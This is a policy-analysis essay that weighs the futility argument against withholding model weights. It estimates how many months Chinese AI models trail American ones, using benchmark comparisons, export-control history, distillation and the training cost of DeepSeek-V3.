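# Chinese AI labs under US export controls: how fast a major power can match American models without their weights

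## The claim and what it takes to test it

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Over the same period the leading American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have kept the weights of their best models private. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Chinese companies have therefore had to train rival models with fewer chips, and they have stayed close. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalled that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. By July 2026, after the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models, the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. But in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put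 the possible gap at up to nine months.

Some advocates of open release argue from this record that if China can match an American model within months without its weights, keeping weights private gains little against a major power. They add that it deprives everybody else of models they could run and adapt themselves.

One can favour open release without accepting the futility argument. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* supports it on competitive grounds, arguing that developers who want a model to download increasingly start with a Chinese one, partly because American open releases are sporadic. It proposes that American labs get antitrust protection for cooperating on security and, in return, publish capable models on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The futility argument is a narrower claim and needs four premises.

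1. Chinese labs are only a few months behind. The usual measure is the lag, the months between the release of an American model with a given test score and the release of the first Chinese model to match that score. It moves with the choice of tests, and it leaves out the time for which American labs keep a finished model to themselves. (Evidence: *How far behind Chinese models are*.)
2. They would stay that close without American help. Help here means American chips, ideas that American labs have published or proven, and the answers of American models. If the lag is short because of these, it is partly a product of American policy, and a different policy could lengthen it. (Evidence: *What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train*, *Computing power under export controls*, *Training more with fewer chips* and *Training on the answers of American models*.)
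3. A delay of that size has little value. This depends on what anyone would do with the months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the stakes plainly: whatever worries people about the strongest American model today, they should expect from a Chinese one about half a year later. (Evidence: *What a delay of months is worth*.)
4. What holds for China holds for other major powers. The claim is general and the record comes from one country. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours, and few states have companies the size of Alibaba or ByteDance. (Evidence: *Whether other states could do what China has done*.)

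Refuting any of these claims would weaken the argument, but to different degrees. If the lag is long, the argument fails for China. If the lag is short only because of American help, withholding weights still gains little, but only while that help continues. If the claim doesn't generalise to other states, the argument could still hold for China.

People who cite the short lag disagree most about how much a few months are worth. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If he is right, any months gained by withholding weights are worth having too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called China "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips. An 80,000 Hours piece, whose author favours slowing AI development for safety, quotes both men and adds that selling more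 chips would suit Huang's business and that Sacks held stakes in hundreds of AI-related companies.

### Weights, training and release

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program turns the text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with the model's own stored numbers, which are called weights or parameters. The large Chinese models of late 2026 have from about half a trillion to almost three trillion weights. The program is short by comparison, and the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned.

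Training sets a model's weights, starting from random numbers. The model predicts the next token in a passage of text, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to improve that prediction. In pre-training, developers repeat this over trillions of tokens of general text, which takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. In post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed, such as code that passes its tests. The model learns long reasoning, tool use and its manner with users at this stage.

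The division matters for Chinese labs because a shortage of chips limits pre-training most. They tend to catch up in post-training, as Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* explains. American companies allege that they do this partly through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. A lab can also post-train the same base model again. According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's current flagship is a further trained version of its predecessor. Published costs can also be incomplete. The figure of about $6 million that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025 covers only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it.

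OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only as closed models, which means the weights stay on servers that the company controls or trusts. Outsiders use the models through an app or an API, the paid interface for programmers, and the company can log their requests, refuse them or end the service. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

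Nobody can do that to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Users can run it on their own machines and train it further, within the terms of its licence. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that they do not necessarily get the training data, so "open-weight" is more exact than "open-source", which newspapers often use. Hardware also limits which models they can run. At one byte per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 2.8 terabytes, the memory of about 35 of Nvidia's H100 training chips.

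A developer can't take back an open release, so one who worries about misuse has to act before it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro. According to company figures in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published model solves 81% of the problems on one hard security test, a fairly modest reduction from the unrestricted model's 90.5%.

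Paying users of a closed model receive its answers, and someone who collects millions of them can use them to train another model. Withholding a model's weights is a separate decision from withholding access to it, and American labs have mostly withheld only the weights.

### What the export controls restrict

US export controls restrict a different input by requiring a licence to supply certain chips, equipment or computing services to China and some other states. The H100 has needed a licence since 2022, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Other restrictions, some imposed jointly with the Dutch government, cover the very fast memory that AI chips need and the machines that make the most advanced chips.

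These rules leave Chinese labs short of computing power without cutting them off. Chinese firms have bought graphics cards that fall just under the limits, some have used smuggled chips, and many have rented American chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department restricted renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for arrangements outside the US above the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s, and gives operators who already provide such services 90 days to obtain them.

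### The Chinese labs in late 2026

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, currently has a small model in place of a flagship. On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion weights, described it as the smallest of a new family, and began phasing out its previous flagship, V4-Pro. An update followed on 17 October. DeepSeek's (2026) list of releases for developers still did not include V4.1-Pro, the intended successor, on 10 November. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* describes a five-hour outage in October, which some experts attributed to a lack of computing power.

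The e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen, the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. On 16 November, Alibaba launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights. It kept those weights private, a break with earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Smaller open versions are due to follow.

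The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Tom's Hardware ranks it as the strongest Chinese model and the strongest open-weight model from any country, but how strong it is remains less clear. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 65.7% at command-line work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though news.at cautioned at the launch that nobody had checked these results independently. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs many tests on every model, it scores 47, against 65 for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2.

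Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.4 model on 23 November, building it on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The larger GLM-5.5, with about three trillion weights, was due the same month but has not come out. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (Reuters, via The Business Times).

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main models proprietary. It launched Seed 2.1 in June through its own cloud service (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbids the lab to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, Chinese media paraphrased his reasoning as being that copying Claude can keep closing the gap but will hardly ever lead to overtaking. The ban seems to have slowed ByteDance's progress relative to its peers, according to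 press reports collected in DoNews' *字节Seed*. If so, that is a small piece of evidence on how much the other labs have gained from American models.

The last two companies in the group are MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, and Xiaomi, best known for its phones. Both appear in Anthropic's accusations of distillation, and MiniMax accounted for by far the largest share of the Chinese traffic that Anthropic disclosed in February.

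Most of these companies publish the weights of their best models, so the argument applies beyond China. Once Moonshot puts Kimi on Hugging Face, everyone else is roughly as far behind American models as Chinese companies are, including states and groups that could never train such a model themselves. Publishing weights is a commercial strategy. Companies that are behind gain trust and users abroad by giving models away, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues. They also forgo revenue, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, by 80,000 Hours' count.

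It may also not last. Alibaba has just closed its flagship model, and on 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on AI technology. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, in The Straits Times, reports that the draft would cover the weights of models trained on "important data" that either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and would ease licensing for open-source exports, so its effect on future Kimi releases is hard to predict. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, though the ministries have not settled the final text.

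### The lag and the delay from withholding

Much of the dispute conflates two quantities. One is the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, which anyone can estimate from test scores and release dates. The other is the extra delay caused by withholding weights, which is how much later China gets a given capability than it would have if the American developer had published the weights. The date in that hypothetical case can't be observed, so it has to be estimated.

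Suppose an American lab releases a model in January and a Chinese lab matches it in August, a lag of seven months. If the American lab had published the weights in January, any Chinese company with enough hardware could have run the model then. For the use of this one model, withholding the weights therefore set China back by about seven months. Even a short lag is an effect of withholding, and whether it is negligible depends on how much those months matter.

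It is harder to estimate how long secret weights would delay Chinese labs in matching later American models. A Chinese lab with the American weights could train them further and might reach the next American level sooner. It might also gain little, since further training takes chips, which it lacks. The delay also depends on other policies. Secrecy would delay Chinese labs longer if American labs managed to stop distillation, but it would probably delay them less if Washington dropped its chip controls, because they could then match American models faster on their own.

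ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how far behind Chinese labs would be if they could not follow American work at all. It calls this following "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind a leader and uses far less energy. Drafting includes distillation, using efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, buying training data a few months later at a much lower price, and theft. Estimating the lag without drafting means imagining Chinese labs with less American help than they have now, whereas estimating what withheld weights would add means imagining them with more. A large effect from drafting therefore doesn't show how much the weights themselves would be worth.

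Since the autumn, American labs and the Commerce Department have begun in earnest to take away some of the help Chinese labs relied on. The people who spoke to Reuters say Moonshot has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta as those from OpenAI and Anthropic have become harder to copy. They say it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, which could delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, to the middle of 2027. These forecasts came from unnamed insiders within days of the new rule, and a lab that wants the rule softened has some reason to sound pessimistic.

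## How far behind Chinese models are

Published estimates for 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from a few weeks to nine months. Much of that spread comes from which tests evaluators choose and which date they count from. Measuring the gap is harder than counting the months between one lab's own releases, as Moonshot's insiders did, because it requires deciding which two models are equally good.

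### Turning scores into months

Measuring the lag requires a common score and two release dates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules) into one score per model. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Z.ai's GLM-5.1, for example, came out on 7 April 2026 with an ECI of 149.94, nearly identical to GPT-5's. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the lag is eight months.

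Epoch counts the lag differently. For each day, it takes the trailing group's best model and finds the most recent date on which the leading group had nothing better. American labs released nothing clearly stronger than GPT-5 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45. GLM-5.1 had therefore caught up with the American frontier as it stood in mid-November, so the same two scores that give a lag of eight months give less than five under Epoch's rule. The eight-month figure measures how long China took to match GPT-5, so it is better for judging what OpenAI achieved by keeping GPT-5's weights private. The shorter figure measures how long ago American labs had moved past that level when China reached it.

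The lag also grows by a day every day that the best Chinese model stays the same, then shrinks when a strong new one is released. Journalists tend to write about the lag in the week of such a release, when it is smallest.

A gap in points or per cent is easier to compute than a lag in months, but also easier to misread, because it can shrink while the lag stays the same. Suppose American models score 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% on a test at six-month intervals, and Chinese models reach each score six months later. The gap falls from 20 points to 10 and then to 5, but the lag is always six months. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap has followed a similar path. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives it as 10% to 15% on average over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the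 state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Seven weeks later, the best Chinese model scored 28% below the best American one on Artificial Analysis's index (47 against 65). New American releases account for some of that jump, but most of it probably comes from using a different measure.

To convert a gap in ECI points into months, one needs to know how fast the frontier was rising. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. A 7-point gap therefore equals six months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

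### Epoch's two comparisons

Epoch AI has compared American and Chinese models directly, using scores up to December 2025. Every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch treats scores within one point as equal and leaves out the first model from each country because neither was likely to be at the true frontier.

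The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Later lags were shorter but uneven. Alibaba's Qwen3 matched the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro within four months. No Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, by the end of Epoch's series. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in late January 2026, nine months after o3's release. The lag for GPT-5 was then eight months, nearly half the 2024 figure but double that of mid-2025.

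Other estimates are close to seven months. 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk estimates six to seven, but it starts from Epoch's average, so its estimate adds little independent support.

Epoch AI also compared open-weight models from any country with closed ones, and found that the open models lagged by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025. Its detailed method gives 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and a gap of 7 ECI points. That lag is half the Chinese one, largely because American companies also published weights. In 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with the best closed model of the day, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so for a while there was no gap. Since then the strongest open models have mostly been Chinese.

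Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for near-ties. Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these trials. If Epoch had required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag would have been six months.

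Chinese models look further behind when the gap is measured in points rather than months. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap is worth about seven months. Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch's estimate of four months and the American government's estimate of eight, which newspapers have contrasted, are therefore closer than they look.

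### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The government figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's new flagship. It found that V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which had been released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own data suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

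CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. V4 could not have trained on one of them, PortBench, because CAISI built it and has not published it. V4 is also unlikely to have trained on the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, because at most a few outside parties have seen its puzzles. The results for V4 and two American models explain most of the disagreement.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
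|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
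| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All five | Combined score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

On the five science and mathematics tests, V4 matches or slightly beats Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek claimed. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the cybersecurity, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tests. CAISI weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain, so these three carry half the total weight of the nine benchmarks. Giving them less weight would yield a shorter lag from the same results.

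To combine the tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. On its combined score, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. Where V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

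Using odds also deals with the ceiling problem. V4 and GPT-5.5 are three percentage points apart on the SMT mathematics test and 34 apart on PortBench, but in odds both gaps are about a factor of four. Tests this close to the ceiling still provide little information, though. On OTIS-AIME, which has 30 problems, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by one problem.

DeepSeek's flagship, V4, also scored close to GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model that got 749 on the combined scale. V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs, so it was a competitive product despite being eight months behind the best models.

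### Objections to CAISI's method

When the evaluation appeared, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI is part of the US government and likely has a political agenda. It also noted that the American lead was widening on CAISI's chart but had stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index.

The agency committed to the full set of tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. It ran V4 on chips it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA result to rule out a faulty set-up. I therefore doubt the charge of cherry-picking, although a set of tests chosen in advance can still favour one side.

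CAISI's evaluation still has weaknesses. Outsiders can't check the PortBench result. CAISI ran V4 on only part of the cybersecurity test and estimated the full score statistically. It also capped the tokens a model could use per task, at 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified and a million on PortBench and the cybersecurity test, counted by its own weighting. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of these caps. The caps were the same for all models, but they put models that need more tokens at a disadvantage.

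A single ability score is also a simplification, because the formula assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither ability well. V4's lag probably ranges from about two months in science and mathematics to eight or more in the domains where it did worst.

### Tuning to public tests

The weak results on unseen tests suggest that Chinese labs may train towards the public ones. This can happen without cheating, because a lab that checks its progress against a well-known benchmark every week will tend to keep whatever raises that score, whether or not it helps elsewhere. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly for this reason, and warns that its four-month figure may therefore understate the gap.

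Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it at most about two months behind American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6.

Scores on public and private tests give mixed evidence that Chinese models are tuned to public tests. In SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, models fix real problems in well-known software projects. In PortBench, which is private, they rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified and 42% on PortBench. GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%, so its lead over GLM-5.2 grows from 6 points on the public test to 36 on the private one. Opus 4.8 scored 87% and 61%,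 so its lead grows only from 12 points to 19, and its odds of solving a task are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. The larger gap with GPT-5.5 may reflect tuning, or GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at PortBench. The cybersecurity test on which V4 did badly is also public, so exposure to the questions can't be the only reason some results are better than others. Chinese models may also be weaker at long tasks that require many steps with tools than at questions with short answers.

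I would still discount a lab's own comparison by a few months. For V4 and GLM-5.2, the developer's claim and CAISI's finding were about four to six months apart.

### Cybersecurity

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured the lag only in cybersecurity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, reports that the institute found the gap between open and closed models shrank this year. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, while the gap for most of 2025 was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* dates the wider gap to the start of 2025 instead, which would mean the gap narrowed much more slowly.

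CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 falls within the British range. The model matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity, which put it four months behind, compared with six months overall. But cybersecurity was among V4's worst domains, so Chinese models are not consistently weak in it.

The practical gap is smaller than the measured one because CAISI, to measure the American models' full capabilities, tested them without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's tests of exploit development (writing code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it), and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its remaining refusals. An ordinary user may therefore get more help with an attack from a Chinese model several months behind than from the best American one.

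### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, did more than any other model to convince people that the gap was vanishing. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours it also led the coding leaderboard of Arena, a widely watched ranking site, which NDTV notes no Chinese model had done before.

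On those rankings, one could reasonably say China was weeks behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the lag at four months at least, with a median guess of six. He thought K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and noted that Moonshot ran all the benchmarks at maximum effort, usually with far more tokens than Fable or Sol use on similar tests. At 2.8 trillion weights, K3 was also the largest open model to date, which he thought explained many of its gains. A preliminary, unofficial ECI score put it exactly on the Chinese trend line. If that score is right, K3 was about as good as one would have predicted from earlier Chinese models, and people were excited because it came out at a favourable moment.

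*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the first government results a week after the launch. The two institutes tested only cybersecurity and did not estimate the lag in months.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 on none.

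In another exercise, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the strongest American models. Because the network has no active defenders, success shows little more than that K3 can attack small, poorly protected systems.

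The ExploitBench scores give a rough lower bound on the lag. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI measured GPT-5.5, released in late April, at 41%. K3 still scored below that in mid-July, so it trailed by at least almost three months. The comparison is loose, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier report and 24% in this one. It also relies on a single benchmark, which is why the institutes attach wide error bars to K3's overall cybersecurity score. Cybersecurity is becoming a worse guide to Chinese models in general, since Moonshot deliberately left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training.

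### The standings at the end of November

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has about 750 billion weights, roughly a quarter as many as K3. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* found the model more or less at the frontier on coding benchmarks that involve many steps and tools, ahead of K3 on many tests and of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Epoch was again less favorable and, according to Tom's Hardware, put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. This is presumably how long the American frontier took to advance from GLM-5.3's level to Opus 5.5's. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open-weight models in general were three to six months behind.

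K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July, but by late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Part of the drop came from changes to the index. Artificial Analysis had just revised its method and added tests, including one of how often a model invents facts, on which Chinese models did slightly worse. K3.1 Pro scored 47, 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2, but converting that gap into months would require knowing when an American model would first have scored 47 under the new method.

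On other tests, Chinese models released in the autumn are among the leaders. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean article on the November releases, compares DeepSeek V4.1-Flash with Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. DeepSeek scores 36.8 to Opus's 56.3 without tools, but 63.9 to 63.6 when both can search and run code. V4.1-Flash also beats Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests of practical programming.

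So the lag depends on whether the model has to know the answer or may look it up. I'd guess this is because a small model can't store as much, and a search engine makes up for that. For many paying customers, the score with tools is the relevant one. It is a weaker guide to research mathematics and long programming jobs, where the Chinese company Tencent admits in the documents for its new model that a gap remains.

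The size of the gap in the autumn is hard to judge. Alibaba launched a preview of Qwen4-Max without any benchmark scores, according to OhmyNews, and the larger models expected from DeepSeek and Z.ai are late, more because of computing power than testing.

### Models that American labs keep to themselves

All these figures measure the lag from when an American lab releases a model to customers. ChinaTalk says that OpenAI and Anthropic frequently keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Its author therefore adds two months to the lag, which would bring it to about nine. He thinks it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow American work. The two months are his personal estimate, and the true figure must vary a lot between models.

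The measured gap can depend heavily on whether it starts at a model's announcement or its release. According to Epoch's table, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it to customers on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it 13 months after the announcement and nine months after the release.

Which date to use depends on the purpose. A comparison of what the two countries' labs can do in private should count from the day the model was finished. The argument about withheld weights should usually count from the release date, because a lab that published its weights would most likely do so at release, so the model would be secret until then under either policy.

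### Whether the lag is shrinking

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, months for China to match a given American model | 14 (GPT-4, matched May 2024) | 9 (o3), 8 (GPT-5, matched April 2026) |
| Epoch AI, open against closed models | about 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| CAISI, overall score | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, five domains) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026, four domains) |
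| UK AISI, cybersecurity, as NDTV reports it | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, as ChinaTechNews reports it | 10 to 15% (average over the previous year) | 6% (June 2026) |

Chinese labs have clearly become faster at catching up since 2024, when matching GPT-4 took them more than a year. Since early 2025 the lag appears roughly flat. Epoch's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones rose by a month, but Epoch used a different counting rule for the second period, and the new figure is well within the uncertainty of the old one. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell by two months, but it is based on one model at each end, and the tests for GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest domains. UK AISI's figures are the best evidence that the lag in months has narrowed, but they cover only cybersecurity.

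The gap in benchmark percentages has shrunk the most, but it is the weakest evidence that Chinese models are catching up. As in the toy example, scores converge as they near the test's maximum, so a steady lag of half a year would produce much the same decline.

Since September, new American releases and weaker Chinese results on Artificial Analysis's revised index have suggested a longer lag. But the nine months in Tom's Hardware's headline is a projection, which starts from Mozilla's three to six months and adds what might happen if American labs stopped distillation and chips became scarcer. The measurements support a lag of somewhere between six and eight months in general ability, counted from public release. The lag is shorter on mathematics and coding benchmarks and longer on some unfamiliar tasks. The futility argument's first premise still holds if "a few months" can mean as many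 as eight, though the lag is much longer than the weeks people were talking about in July.

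## What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

The best-known evidence on the cost of staying a few months behind the frontier comes from DeepSeek, which said in December 2024 that training its model V3 cost $5.576 million. That figure is probably sound as the price of the final training run alone. If it were the whole price of a near-frontier model, dozens of states could afford one, and keeping weights private would protect very little.

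### How DeepSeek got to $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures training in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 and post-training 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million, or about 57 days with all 2,048 chips running. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

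The rental price is the weakest part of the estimate. DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own, so the $2 hourly rate is hypothetical. Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the same kind of chip in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article. At those prices, training V3 would have cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

Many people also doubted the GPU-hours, so Epoch AI checked them against the amount of computation that training requires. Training takes about six FLOP (arithmetic operations) per token for every weight in use, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its chips could have done more than four times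 as much in the hours DeepSeek reported. Epoch thought the hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and saw no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs.

DeepSeek also stated that the sum excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model to see how much it contributes.

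### How people misread it

V3 came out on 26 December 2024, when much of the Western industry was on holiday. The excitement started after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 on published tests, and journalists covering it picked up the V3 cost figure. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, described "$6M" as the main headline of that week and compared it to taking one line from a product's bill of materials and calling it the product's price.

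Academics repeated the error. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models, without mentioning the costs DeepSeek had excluded.

R1 set off a selloff in global technology stocks and raised doubts about how much American companies were spending on AI, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models*. Investors reasoned that if good models were this cheap, the world had bought too many chips. Patel and colleagues thought this was backwards, because demand for the new models was already pushing up the price of Nvidia's H100 and H200.

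DeepSeek can't fairly be blamed for any of this. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* originally called the cited numbers "not yet true". After a reader pointed out DeepSeek's own caveat, it added a note that the objection was mostly to the public's reaction.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and that operating them cost $944 million. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 2021, and the two still share their computers. According to SemiAnalysis, they have about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips between them, which they use for trading, serving customers, research and training.

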